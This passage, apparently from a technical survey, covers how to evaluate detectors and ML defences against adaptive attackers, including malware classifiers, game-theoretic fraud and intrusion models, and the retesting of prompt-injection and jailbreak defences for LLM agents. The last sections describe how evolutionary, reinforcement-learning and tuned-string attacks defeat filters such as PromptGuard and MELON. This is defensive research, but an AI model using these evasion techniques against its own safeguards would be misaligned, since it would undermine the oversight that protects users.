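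To find conserved features, the researchers deleted the objects in a malicious PDF one at a time and ran the remaining file in the sandbox. If the file was still harmful, the attacker could do without the corresponding feature. If the harm stopped, they put an object from a harmless PDF in the same place and counted the feature as conserved only if the file was still harmless. Results sometimes differed between files, so they dropped a feature if the files that could do without it outnumbered the files that needed it by at least three to one. This left 8 conserved features for SL2013, 7 for Hidost and 4 for PDFRate-B. The procedure works only for yes-or-no features, so PDFRate-R has no conserved features.

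Ordinary statistics would not have found the conserved features. When the researchers used a standard method to pick the 8 most useful features for SL2013, only 3 were conserved. Many features predict malware well just because attackers haven't bothered to change them. For example, malicious PDFs often have no author's name, but an attacker can easily add one.

Fixing the conserved features during retraining raised SL2013 from 62% to 87% and Hidost from 70% to 100%, and recovered much of the accuracy on ordinary files. But the results depended on which features were fixed. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the features that involve JavaScript, which an expert would probably choose, SL2013 reached 100% but Hidost fell to 53%, below the 70% it reached with no fixed features.

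A detector can't rely on the conserved features alone. A version of SL2013 that used only those 8 withstood every EvadeML attack, but it missed 11% of unaltered malicious files when set to flag 4% of harmless ones. Attackers can also hide conserved features from the detector. One attack in the study wrote certain names in an alternative notation that PDF readers could parse but PDFRate's feature extractor could not. The script was still in the file, but the feature for it was zero. A version of PDFRate-B that used only conserved features caught none of these files, while the version retrained with conserved features held fixed caught 98%.

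### Protection against other attacks

SL2013's 96% after retraining on EvadeML measures its robustness only to EvadeML. When Tong and colleagues tried attacks that the retraining had not used, the ranking of the defences reversed. Against MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose which features to add, most of the detectors retrained on EvadeML stopped 0% of attacks, while those retrained in feature space with conserved features fixed stopped 100%. (MalGAN altered feature vectors here, but it only added features, which an attacker can do in a real PDF by adding objects.) This is probably because EvadeML, starting from 40 files, produced a narrow range of evasions for the detectors to train on, while the feature-space attack produced a wider range.

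Results on Android apps are less encouraging for feature-space training, which otherwise looks like the better choice once someone has found the conserved features. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger, Dvir and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison without holding any features fixed. MaMaDroid, a detector that models how the parts of an app call one another, detected none of the apps modified by either of two attacks that rearrange an app's code. Retraining on the real attacks raised the detection rates to 77% and 96%, but retraining on either of two feature-space attacks left them at 0%. The real attacks shift many of MaMaDroid's features together, in amounts that depend on the app, and changing features one by one doesn't reproduce that.

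Dyrmishi and colleagues found that feature-space training protected a detector of botnet traffic (traffic from hijacked computers) against realistic attacks, but gave a malware detector no useful protection, no matter how many examples they added. In their analysis, unrealistic examples help when they shift the features in the same direction as real attacks do, and by about the same amount.

Training on one real attack can also weaken a detector against another. After Berger and colleagues retrained a neural network on apps with encrypted text strings, its detection rate for apps that disguised their permission requests fell by 7 percentage points. Retraining on one way of disguising permissions did protect against a closely related one.

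Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested a Windows detector that turns each program into an image. Their feature-space attack changes all the pixels slightly. Their real attack, MalGuise, rewrites parts of the program while keeping it working. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, averaged over five months of malware:

| Detector retrained on | Feature-space attack | MalGuise | Unaltered malware caught |
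|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Feature-space attack | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |

Training against either attack gave little protection against the other. The drop from 12.9% to 10.2% is well within the month-to-month variation, and the same training lowered detection of unaltered malware by almost 13 points. An owner who looked only at the feature-space column would conclude that the original detector was useless and the third one no better, although MalGuise rarely evaded either. Some of the difference may come from access, because the feature-space attacker knew the whole model and MalGuise used only its scores. A better real attack might also evade the detectors more often.

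McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, separated two ways in which a new attack can be new. It can search differently among the same changes, or it can have changes that the defender never trained on. Their attackers hide Android malware by adding fragments of code from harmless apps. REPLICANT learns by trial and error which fragments to add, and an older attack called APG always takes the fragment that lowers the detector's score most. The researchers retrained seven detectors against one attack or the other, using only half of the available fragments, and measured the attack success rate:

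| Attack on the finished detector | Trained against REPLICANT | Trained against APG |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT, same fragments | 8.7% | 49.5% |
| APG, same fragments | 14.6% | 26.6% |
| REPLICANT, all fragments | 91.3% | 96.1% |

Training against REPLICANT also protected the detector well against APG, probably because REPLICANT tries many different combinations while it learns, and all of them go into the training data. This protection almost disappeared once the attacker had the other half of the fragments, and the detector then failed nine times out of ten. An evaluator who tested only with the fragments used in training would have reported an attack success rate of 9% or 15%.

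### Testing with an attack the training did not use

Developers still often test a hardened detector with the attack that hardened it. *Phantomware* (2026) criticises an evaluation of EXE-scanner, another malware detector, because its test files came from the same attacks as its training files, which leaves its performance against other attacks unknown. A fair test needs an attack that the model used for training did not generate, and the studies above suggest how to set one up:

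1. Hold back a whole method of attack, and also some of the changes that attackers can make. McFadden and colleagues' detectors passed the first test and failed the second.
2. Run the attack afresh on the finished detector. Files made to beat an earlier version are a static evaluation.
3. Run every file that gets through, to confirm that it still does what the attacker wants.
4. Try the same attack on an unprotected detector. If it fails there too, its failure against the hardened one is weak evidence. MalGuise succeeded only 12.9% of the time against Li and colleagues' unprotected detector, but over 90% of the time against a different one, so they could at least rule out a broken attack.
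5. Report each attack separately, next to the share of harmless files flagged. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, retraining cut the average attack success rate from 56% to 25%, but the improvement varied from attack to attack. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier retrained PDF detector that wrongly flagged up to 85% of harmless files.

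## Scoring a detector at equilibrium: fraud, intrusion and randomised thresholds

Even testing a finished detector against a new attack covers only one round of a longer contest, because the owner can retrain and the attacker can adapt again. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010) proposed judging detectors and features by their performance at equilibrium, when neither side can gain from another change, in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*.

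Their motivating example is malware that sends spam from infected computers. Suppose an alarm goes off when a computer sends more than a certain number of emails a day. The malware's author responds by sending fewer from each machine, and the owner responds by lowering the threshold. Eventually both have to stop, because sending even fewer emails would make the malware unprofitable and a lower threshold would flag too many ordinary computers. If the remaining errors are unacceptable to the owner, they need different features or a way to make disguises more expensive, because more retraining won't help.

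### Finding the equilibrium

In this game the attacker leads:

1. The attacker chooses a transformation T, which is a rule for changing malicious inputs.
2. The owner sees the changed inputs and retrains the detector on them. The type of detector and its features stay the same.
3. The attacker earns a profit from each malicious input that gets through. The more T changes an input, the smaller the profit.

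The attacker can foresee the retraining, and so picks the T that maximises

W(T) = average profit per malicious input, after the owner has retrained against T

where detected inputs count as zero. The detector's equilibrium error rate is its error rate after retraining against that T.

There is usually no formula for the best T, so Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues search for it by simulated annealing. They evaluate each candidate T by applying it to a sample of malicious inputs, retraining the detector and averaging the profits. The search starts from a random T and repeatedly tries a nearby one. It always moves to the new T if W is higher. If W is lower, it moves with probability exp[(W_new − W_old)/temperature], so it can leave a T that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The temperature falls during the search, so moves to a lower W become rare.

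Retraining at every step makes the method very slow when there are many features. The shortcut used in those cases is to work out the attacker's best change to each feature separately and then combine the changes.

### Features that look good at first

A small example shows why the initial error rate can be a poor guide. A detector can use one of three features. Each feature has an average of 1 in legitimate inputs, a higher average in malicious ones, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. Half of all inputs are malicious, and an unaltered malicious input earns the attacker 1 if it gets through. The initial error rates below follow from these distributions.

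| Feature | Average in malicious inputs | Attacker's loss per unit of change | Initial error rate | Equilibrium error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 7% | 23% |

Feature 3 performs best at first and worst at equilibrium, because the attacker can change it without penalty. Its error rate rises no higher than 23% only because this attacker has to multiply every value by the same number and so can't copy legitimate inputs exactly. Feature 2 performs best at equilibrium, ahead of the feature with the largest penalty for changes, because it detects attacks fairly well at first and carries a fairly large penalty for changes.

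In a larger simulation, 30% of inputs were malicious. A detector using one pair of features had an error rate of 2.3% at first and 29.7% at equilibrium, hardly better than flagging nothing. With another pair, the error rate rose only from 7.7% to 12.5%.

The owner's payoff can replace the error rate as the measure of a detector. Kantarcıoğlu and Xi, in *Adversarial Data Mining*, also considered using the attacker's profit or how much the attacker changes its inputs. They preferred the owner's payoff because an attacker who gets more inputs past the detector may have had to change them so much that they do little harm.

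### Loan applications

The main case study used 5,850 applications to LendingClub, an online lender, from data retrieved in February 2010. Applicants could lie about some details, such as home ownership, which the company never verified. A naive Bayes classifier had to tell good borrowers from bad ones using 15 features. The two groups were about the same size, so guessing would be right half the time.

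| Situation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody adapts | 89.95% |
| Bad applicants can change every feature for free | 61.52% |
| Five of the credit features cost $500 per step to improve | 72.28% |
| Classifier uses only the better half of the features after adaptation | 70.92% |

(The study's own summary table gives the second figure as 61.25%.) A step here is a move from one band of values to the next, and most numerical features have ten bands.

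Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues conclude that the lender doesn't have to prepare for the worst case, since doing so might mean raising interest rates for everyone and losing good borrowers. The model can also help a lender decide what to verify. For example, checking home ownership makes lying about it more expensive, and the lender can rerun the model with the higher cost to see how much accuracy improves.

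The drop from 90% to 72% is a useful warning about static scores, but neither number is very reliable. The $500 cost per step was an assumption. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers tried $300, $400 and $600, but that range is narrow. Their attacker stood to gain $8,979, the average loan request. Even at $600 a step, moving one feature through all ten bands would cost only $5,400, so lying about any single feature was profitable at every price they tried.

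The initial 90% is probably also too high. To get enough bad borrowers, the researchers took applications that LendingClub had removed, sometimes only for missing paperwork, and made them look worse. Among other changes, they cut each applicant's income to a third and tripled the debt-to-income ratio. This would have made bad borrowers easier to spot before anyone adapted.

### Whether the attacker should lead

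Brückner and Scheffer objected to this order of moves because it leaves the owner with an ordinary training problem. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues answer that the owner sets the terms of the game by choosing the features and the type of classifier before it starts. Many owners also do, in practice, retrain in response to new attacks.

The objection still affects how to read the score, because an equilibrium error rate from this game describes a detector that its owner has already retrained on the new attacks and leaves out the losses before the retraining. *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, states that once the game reaches equilibrium, neither side will want to change its strategy, even if they play again. For the attacker, this depends on the owner responding to every change before the attacker can profit from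 it.

### A loud attack and a quiet one

Dritsoula and colleagues have both sides move at once and allow both to randomise. The attacker chooses a behaviour v, such as how often to access a server, for a reward of R(v). The penalty for detection, c_d, represents profits lost from future attacks. The payoffs are

Attacker: R(v) − c_d if the classifier flags v, and R(v) if it doesn't

Defender: −(attacker's payoff) − [(1 − p)/p]·c_fa·(share of normal users flagged)

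Here p is the probability that a user is an attacker and c_fa is the cost of one false alarm. There are (1 − p)/p normal users for every attacker, so the last term is the cost of false alarms per attack.

Suppose that a loud attack earns 6, a quiet one earns 2, and detection costs the attacker 5. A strict filter catches both attacks and costs 1 in false alarms. A lenient filter catches only the loud attack and has no false alarms. The table gives the attacker's payoff first in each cell:

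| | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| Loud attack | 1, −2 | 1, −1 |
| Quiet attack | −3, 2 | 2, −2 |

If the defender always uses the lenient filter and the attacker knows it, the attacker's best response is the quiet attack, and the defender gets −2. If the defender always uses the strict filter, the best response is the loud attack, because the filter catches both attacks and the loud one has the higher payoff. The defender again gets −2, this time from false alarms it could have avoided, because the lenient filter would also have caught the loud attack.

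If the defender uses the strict filter with probability s, the loud attack earns 1 either way and the quiet one earns −3s + 2(1 − s) = 2 − 5s on average. These are equal at s = 0.2. If the attack is quiet with probability q, the strict filter gives the defender −2 + 4q and the lenient one gives −1 − q. These are equal at q = 0.2. At equilibrium, the defender uses the strict filter 20% of the time, the attack is quiet 20% of the time, and the defender's expected payoff is −1.2.

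| Strict filter used | Attacker's best response | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Quiet | 2 | −2 |
| 10% of the time | Quiet | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| 20% of the time | Either | 1 | −1.2 |
| 50% of the time | Loud | 1 | −1.5 |
| Always | Loud | 1 | −2 |

With the 20% mix, the defender gets −1.2 against either attack, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker being rational. Choosing by catch rate would instead favour the strict filter, which catches every attack, while the equilibrium mix catches only 84% (all the loud attacks and a fifth of the quiet ones).

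The same example shows what happens when the attacker leads. An attacker who has to commit to one attack will choose the loud one, because the defender would answer the quiet one with the strict filter. The defender answers the loud attack with the lenient filter and gets −1, which looks better than −1.2. But the attacker could then switch to the quiet attack and earn 2 instead of 1 until the defender reacts. (If the attacker could commit to a mix with 20% quiet attacks, the defender would be back at −1.2.)

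### Which thresholds to randomise over

A classifier can flag or ignore each of n possible behaviours, so there are 2ⁿ classifiers. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by randomising over at most n + 1 of them, each of which flags every behaviour that would earn an attacker at least some threshold t. For 20 behaviours, this reduces more than a million classifiers to at most 21.

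The proof works because a classifier affects the payoffs only through the probability that it flags each behaviour. At equilibrium this probability never falls as the attacker's reward rises, and the defender can produce any such pattern by randomising the threshold. A standard method such as logistic regression draws its boundary without taking attackers' rewards into account, so it may be unable to produce the equilibrium pattern however well the defender trains it.

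Number the rewards from lowest to highest as r₁, r₂ and so on. Apart from special cases at the ends of the range, the equilibrium probabilities are

P(threshold is rᵢ) = (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)/c_d

P(attacker chooses rᵢ) = [(1 − p)/p]·(c_fa/c_d)·P(normal user behaves like rᵢ)

Under the first formula, the attacker gains nothing by attacking more loudly. Moving from rᵢ₋₁ to rᵢ earns an extra rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁, but the chance of detection rises just enough to cancel it. In the example, the lenient filter has its threshold at 6, so its probability is (6 − 2)/5 = 80%. Under the second formula, the attacker imitates normal users, but only among the more rewarding behaviours. The defender loses 1 in false alarms per attack by flagging quiet behaviour, so the probability of a quiet attack is 1/5 = 20%.

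Dritsoula and colleagues compute the exact equilibrium by first turning the game into a zero-sum one. The attacker can't affect the penalty for false alarms, so adding it to the attacker's payoff doesn't change the attacker's choices. A zero-sum game of this kind can be written as a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently.

They also give a faster method. The defender always uses an unbroken run of thresholds ending at the highest reward, so an algorithm can try each possible start of the run. The first formula gives most of the probabilities. The remaining probability goes either to the lowest threshold in the run or to flagging nothing, and the algorithm keeps the version with the highest payoff. In the example, 20% remains. Assigning it to the strict filter yields a payoff of −1.2, while assigning it to flagging nothing yields −2.

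One of their experiments also tests how much a new feature helps. A defender who had been counting visits to a valuable server began to measure the share of each user's connections that failed as well, which tends to be high for people scanning a network for weaknesses. The new feature helped a lot while attackers didn't know about it. Once they knew and adapted, most of the benefit disappeared, though the defender was still better off than before.

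### Several types of attacker

The model assumes that the defender knows the attacker's rewards and that the penalty for detection is the same for every attack. Roussillon and Loiseau drop both assumptions. In their game, an attacker of type i gains Uᵢ(v) from an undetected attack and loses Lᵢ(v) from a detected one, and the defender knows only how common each type is.

The defender chooses one number for each type, Gᵢ, which is the most that this type will be able to gain on average. The chance of flagging v is then the lowest one that keeps every type within its limit:

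π(v) = the largest of 0 and [Uᵢ(v) − Gᵢ]/[Uᵢ(v) + Lᵢ(v)] over all types i

A linear programme finds the best limits for the defender. To run the detector, the defender draws a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1 for each input and flags the input if π(v) is at least that number.

The earlier example has one type and a limit of 1. A detected loud attack still earns 1, so its loss is −1 and π = (6 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 1. For a quiet attack, π = (2 − 1)/(2 + 3) = 0.2, as before. Suppose there is also a second type of attacker, for whom detection reduces the payoff by only 2. This type always prefers the loud attack, which earns at least 4. The strict filter is useless against these attackers, so it is worth running only if the first type makes up more than 20% of the total. When it does, the best share for the strict filter is still 20%.

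Roussillon and Loiseau also applied the method to 284,807 real card payments from 2013, replacing the recorded frauds with a fraudster who chooses the amount. The fraudster gains the whole amount if the payment goes through and nothing if the bank stops it, so the probability of flagging a payment becomes π = 1 − G/amount. When blocking a valid payment cost the bank 0.6% of its value, the detector flagged about 90% of €700 payments, which implies a limit G of roughly €70. A fraudster who tries €700 succeeds one time in ten, and one who tries €350 succeeds one time in five, so every amount above €70 is worth the same on average. When blocking a valid payment cost 7.4% of its value, the detector flagged only about 10% of €700 payments. The amount was the only feature in this illustration, so honest customers who spent €700 were flagged as often as a fraudster who tried the same amount.

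### Randomised image classifiers

Similar arguments apply to adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier fail. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, prove that the game between attacker and defender has no Nash equilibrium without randomisation if the attacker has even a slight reason to avoid unnecessary changes. The attacker moves images just across the classifier's boundary, the defender does better by relabelling the area near the boundary, and the attacker then has a reason to move the images differently. Dalvi and colleagues' filter swapped between x and x′ in the same way.

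Pinot and colleagues also prove that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) adds that approximate equilibria always exist when both sides can randomise.

Pinot and colleagues built a mixture that picks one of its classifiers at random for each image, and tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Under one strong adaptive attack, it classified 55% of images correctly, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained on adversarial examples. Under another, the figures were 53% and 35%. These results date from 2020 and were measured against the attacks of that time.

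Many other defences add random noise to the image or inside the classifier. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) distinguishes these defences from mixed strategies because the noise defences often work in practice but generally lack theoretical guarantees.

### Attackers who can try again

In the example, running the strict filter 20% of the time deters quiet attacks only because the attacker loses 5 each time an attack is detected. Suppose the attacker works from throwaway accounts and loses nothing when the defender closes one. The attacker can then repeat the quiet attack until the lenient filter is running, which takes 1.25 attempts on average.

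Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, measured this effect on image classifiers. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. They compared it with a version that used the same noise every time. When an attacker could resubmit the same image, the random version's accuracy fell with each attempt, while the fixed version lost no accuracy because it always gave the same answer.

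Lucas and colleagues conclude that defences should avoid randomness where possible, at least when the attacker knows the whole system. Their other tests mostly support this. With about five or more noisy copies per image, fixed and random smoothing resisted a standard attack equally well, which suggests that the benefit came from voting across the copies. DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a second model, was a partial exception. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with random noise and 67% with one fixed pattern, although alternating between three patterns matched the random version.

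Randomness can also mislead an attacker who is still looking for a weakness, but the attacker can partly overcome this. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), simulated attackers did better once they repeated each test input and discarded those that got inconsistent answers.

These findings are consistent with the equilibrium results, which assume that the attacker gets one attempt or is penalised for each detection. A defender could also draw a filter at random once per account and keep it, so that resubmitting the same input gains nothing. That helps only if new accounts are hard to get, and an attacker who works out which filter an account has been assigned can exploit it like any other fixed filter. Anyone testing a randomised detector therefore needs to find out when a new draw is made and what penalty the attacker faces for a failed attempt.

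## Testing a language model defence with an attacker that adapts to it

In the two-trick game and the fraud models, a short calculation gives the attacker's best response. A language model accepts any text, so nobody can list all the attacker's options and pick the best one. The evaluator has to search instead. In an adaptive test, the evaluator builds an attacker, gives it information about the defence and a way to try out attacks, and records the highest success rate it reaches.

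### A lower bound on the best attacker

Let s(a, d) be the share of attack goals that attack a achieves against defence d. An evaluator who tries attacks a₁ to aₙ can be sure that

highest of s(a₁, d), ..., s(aₙ, d) ≤ highest s(a, d) over every attack a in the action set

The test measures the left-hand side, and the right-hand side is what the attacker's best response would achieve. Apart from sampling error, any attack found therefore gives a lower bound on the right-hand side, provided that its successes are real and the attacker made only permitted changes.

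A search that finds no successful attack gives a lower bound of zero, which the evaluator already knew. Suppose that one in every 100,000 texts gets past a defence. Someone who tries 1,000 texts at random has a 99% chance of finding none that get past it. A guided search should do better, but usually nobody can work out in advance how much better.

Poker is a rare case where this can be checked, because the exact winnings of a perfect opponent against some very simple players are known. *Approximate exploitability* compares two searches on such players. An opponent trained by trial and error found 69% of the available winnings against a player who always calls, and 99% against one who acts at random. An older search built on poker knowledge found 99% and 65%. An evaluator who had used only one search would have underestimated one player's weakness by about a third.

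### Image defences that passed their own tests

Researchers learned this lesson on image classifiers before language models became the main target. An attacker with full access to a classifier usually follows its gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the error fastest. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven worked by making the gradient useless. Adversarial examples still existed, but the standard attack could no longer find them. The researchers designed attacks to get round this and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

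One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns the brightness of each pixel into a row of zeros and ones, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. A classifier with the same kind of adversarial training but no encoding kept about 50%, so the encoding had made the classifier less robust, probably because the developers had trained it against an attack that the encoding had weakened.

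Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its developers called an attack over many random settings "computationally impossible" and reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws, and accuracy dropped to zero.

Developers responded by testing their defences adaptively. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked 13 recent defences from top conferences, chosen to cover different ideas, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Before publishing, they contacted all 13 teams of developers, and the 12 that replied accepted that the attacks worked.

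The developers often described their attacks as adaptive when they were not. Many reused someone else's attack on an earlier defence. Others gave the attacker a score that did not track success, so even the highest-scoring attack could fail. The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced.

A few image defences have withstood adaptive attacks, but they have drawbacks. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still works but scales poorly to large models and does not protect against other kinds of change. Defences with a mathematical guarantee usually cover only the smallest of the changes that people fail to notice.

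### Eight defences for AI agents

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of test to prompt injection in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences, one at a time, on two agents built on small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The attacker had full access to the agent and the defence, and could add a string of text to the injected instructions. On 100 test cases, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence. Without any defence or added string, the injections succeeded 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent.

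Two of the defences target such added strings directly. Perplexity filtering flags text that a language model finds improbable, such as gibberish, and paraphrasing rewrites incoming text to break up a carefully tuned string. For these, the researchers compared strings tuned on an undefended agent with strings tuned on the defence itself:

| Defence | Agent | Success with strings tuned on an undefended agent | Success with strings tuned on this defence |
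|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filtering | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filtering | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

Both columns come from an optimised attack by a well-informed attacker. An evaluator who ran only a strong general-purpose attack would have reported the first column. Adapting the attack also lowered detection rates. A fine-tuned detector flagged 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

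An attacker with this much access could probably achieve even higher rates than those above 50%. Zhan and colleagues tuned each string only to control the agent's first step. The strings worked about 90% of the time when one step was enough to do harm, but only 68% (Vicuna) and 57% (Llama) of the time when the agent had to collect private data and then send it. However, few real attackers have full access, and the study did not test several defences together.

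### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations ran the largest study of this kind. They chose 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections to cover a wide range of techniques. For most of these defences, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

The study distinguishes white-box access from two kinds of black-box access, depending on whether the attacker sees the probabilities behind the model's output or only the output itself. All the attacks repeat the same loop, in which the attacker proposes some texts, scores them, keeps the best and uses them to decide what to propose next. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

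- Gradient methods use the model's internals to choose which words to replace. The researchers found them unreliable on text and used them on only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its own successes and failures. It read the method section of the paper describing each defence, and had five tries per session to improve an attack, with 32 sessions per test case.
- Evolutionary search keeps a varied pool of promising attacks and has a language model rewrite them. A second model comments on each attempt and marks it from 1 to 10, because a bare pass or fail gives the search no sense of progress. It could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.
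- Human attackers took part in an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded.

For each defence, the researchers picked the methods they thought most likely to work. The table gives the main result for each:

| Approach | Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adding instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% for both |
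| | RPO | 98% |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% for both |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Screening inputs with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Running a hidden check | MELON | 95% |
| | DataSentinel, a detector trained against a simulated attacker | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

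Static attacks had succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Against the two prompting defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, they had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but that figure comes from using Spotlighting on top of MetaSecAlign, which already resisted 95% of the static attacks without it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attacks succeeded 28% of the time against Spotlighting and 21% against Prompt Sandwiching, compared with 30% against no defence, so these defences helped little there even against static attacks.

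Attacks on MELON succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary, and raises an alarm if both runs take the same actions. Without that knowledge, an evolutionary search reached a 76% success rate on Llama-3.3 70B, because it found by chance injections that took effect only in the first run. An attacker that knew how MELON worked searched for such injections deliberately and reached 95%.

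### Comparing the defences on one benchmark

The evolutionary search attacked eight of the 12 defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office and travel tasks with tools such as email. Seven of the eight can protect any model, and the table shows how they did on two models from 2025. The static attack is one fixed template that comes with the benchmark. The third column of figures gives the share of harmless tasks the agent completed.

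| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, harmless tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini, static attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 0% | 49% |
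| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A developer who tested a defence on that model with that template could therefore have reported perfect protection even if the defence had no effect.

PIGuard resisted the attacks better than the other filters, but the agent completed only 39% of harmless tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. As with spam filters, part of its resistance may come from blocking too much. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep even this advantage if someone tuned them to a practical false alarm rate.

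The defences also rank differently on the two models. Spotlighting has the lowest rate of all on GPT-5 Mini and the highest of any defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With only 80 test cases, gaps of a few points mean little, and a single run of the search can go well or badly by luck. The researchers warn against comparing rates across all 12 defences, because they used each developer's own test, and those tests have different benchmarks and definitions of success.

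Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers a lot of computing power to test whether a defence could fail. They left open how much effort that takes, so a 95% success rate does not mean that a casual attacker would succeed 95% of the time. The search for attacks used the filters' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not see. The researchers still think detectors are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

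### People against automated search

On 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

This compares one run of the search with a crowd of people, often hundreds per scenario. Individual people performed closer to the search. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Several independent runs of the search would probably have raised its score too. Still, an evaluator who relied on this one run would have missed 9 of the 29 weaknesses, all of which people could find.

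The contest also shows why the average success rate per submission is a poor measure of a defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 43.7% succeeded against Spotlighting, but Spotlighting may not have made the model easier to attack. The contest rewarded short attacks, so participants who had found a working attack had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of it. Different people may also have attempted the two challenges.

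### When the search stalls

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, show how easily a reasonable search can fail against a weak defence. Their attacker uses reinforcement learning and sees only the target's output. It writes a batch of injections for the same task, and each earns a reward rᵢ of 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The attacking model then learns from how far each reward lies from the batch average:

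Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/(σ + ε)

Here r̄ is the average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every injection in the batch fails, every Aᵢ is zero and the attacker learns nothing about how to succeed. If one injection in 1,000 works at the start and a batch contains eight, 99.2% of batches will have no successful injection.

Even when an injection succeeds, the model tends to copy it closely, so its attempts become more and more alike and it stops exploring before it finds a method that works widely. To prevent this, Yin and colleagues built a version that, when successes are rare, rewards variety and gives each success more weight. The standard and modified attackers had the same access to an 8-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, but the standard attacker's success rate stayed near zero while the modified one kept improving.

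Even the modified attacker can stall. *RAISED* (2026) describes running PISmith on its own defence and on other defended models. In most set-ups, the reward never rose above zero. The paper leaves the runs out of its results because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and it claims protection only against static attacks.

### Replies and retests in 2026

Some of the researchers whose defences Nasr and colleagues broke have since accepted the criticism. Two who helped create both StruQ and MetaSecAlign co-wrote *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026). The paper states that static attacks are weak and lead to overestimates of robustness, and it reports a retest of MetaSecAlign on a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. Six static attacks combined succeeded on 28.9% of examples, a basic adaptive attack on 5.5%, and PISmith on 94.0%. PISmith had ten tries at each example,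 but this explains only part of the gap between it and the basic adaptive attack, since ten independent tries at 5.5% each would succeed at least once 43% of the time.

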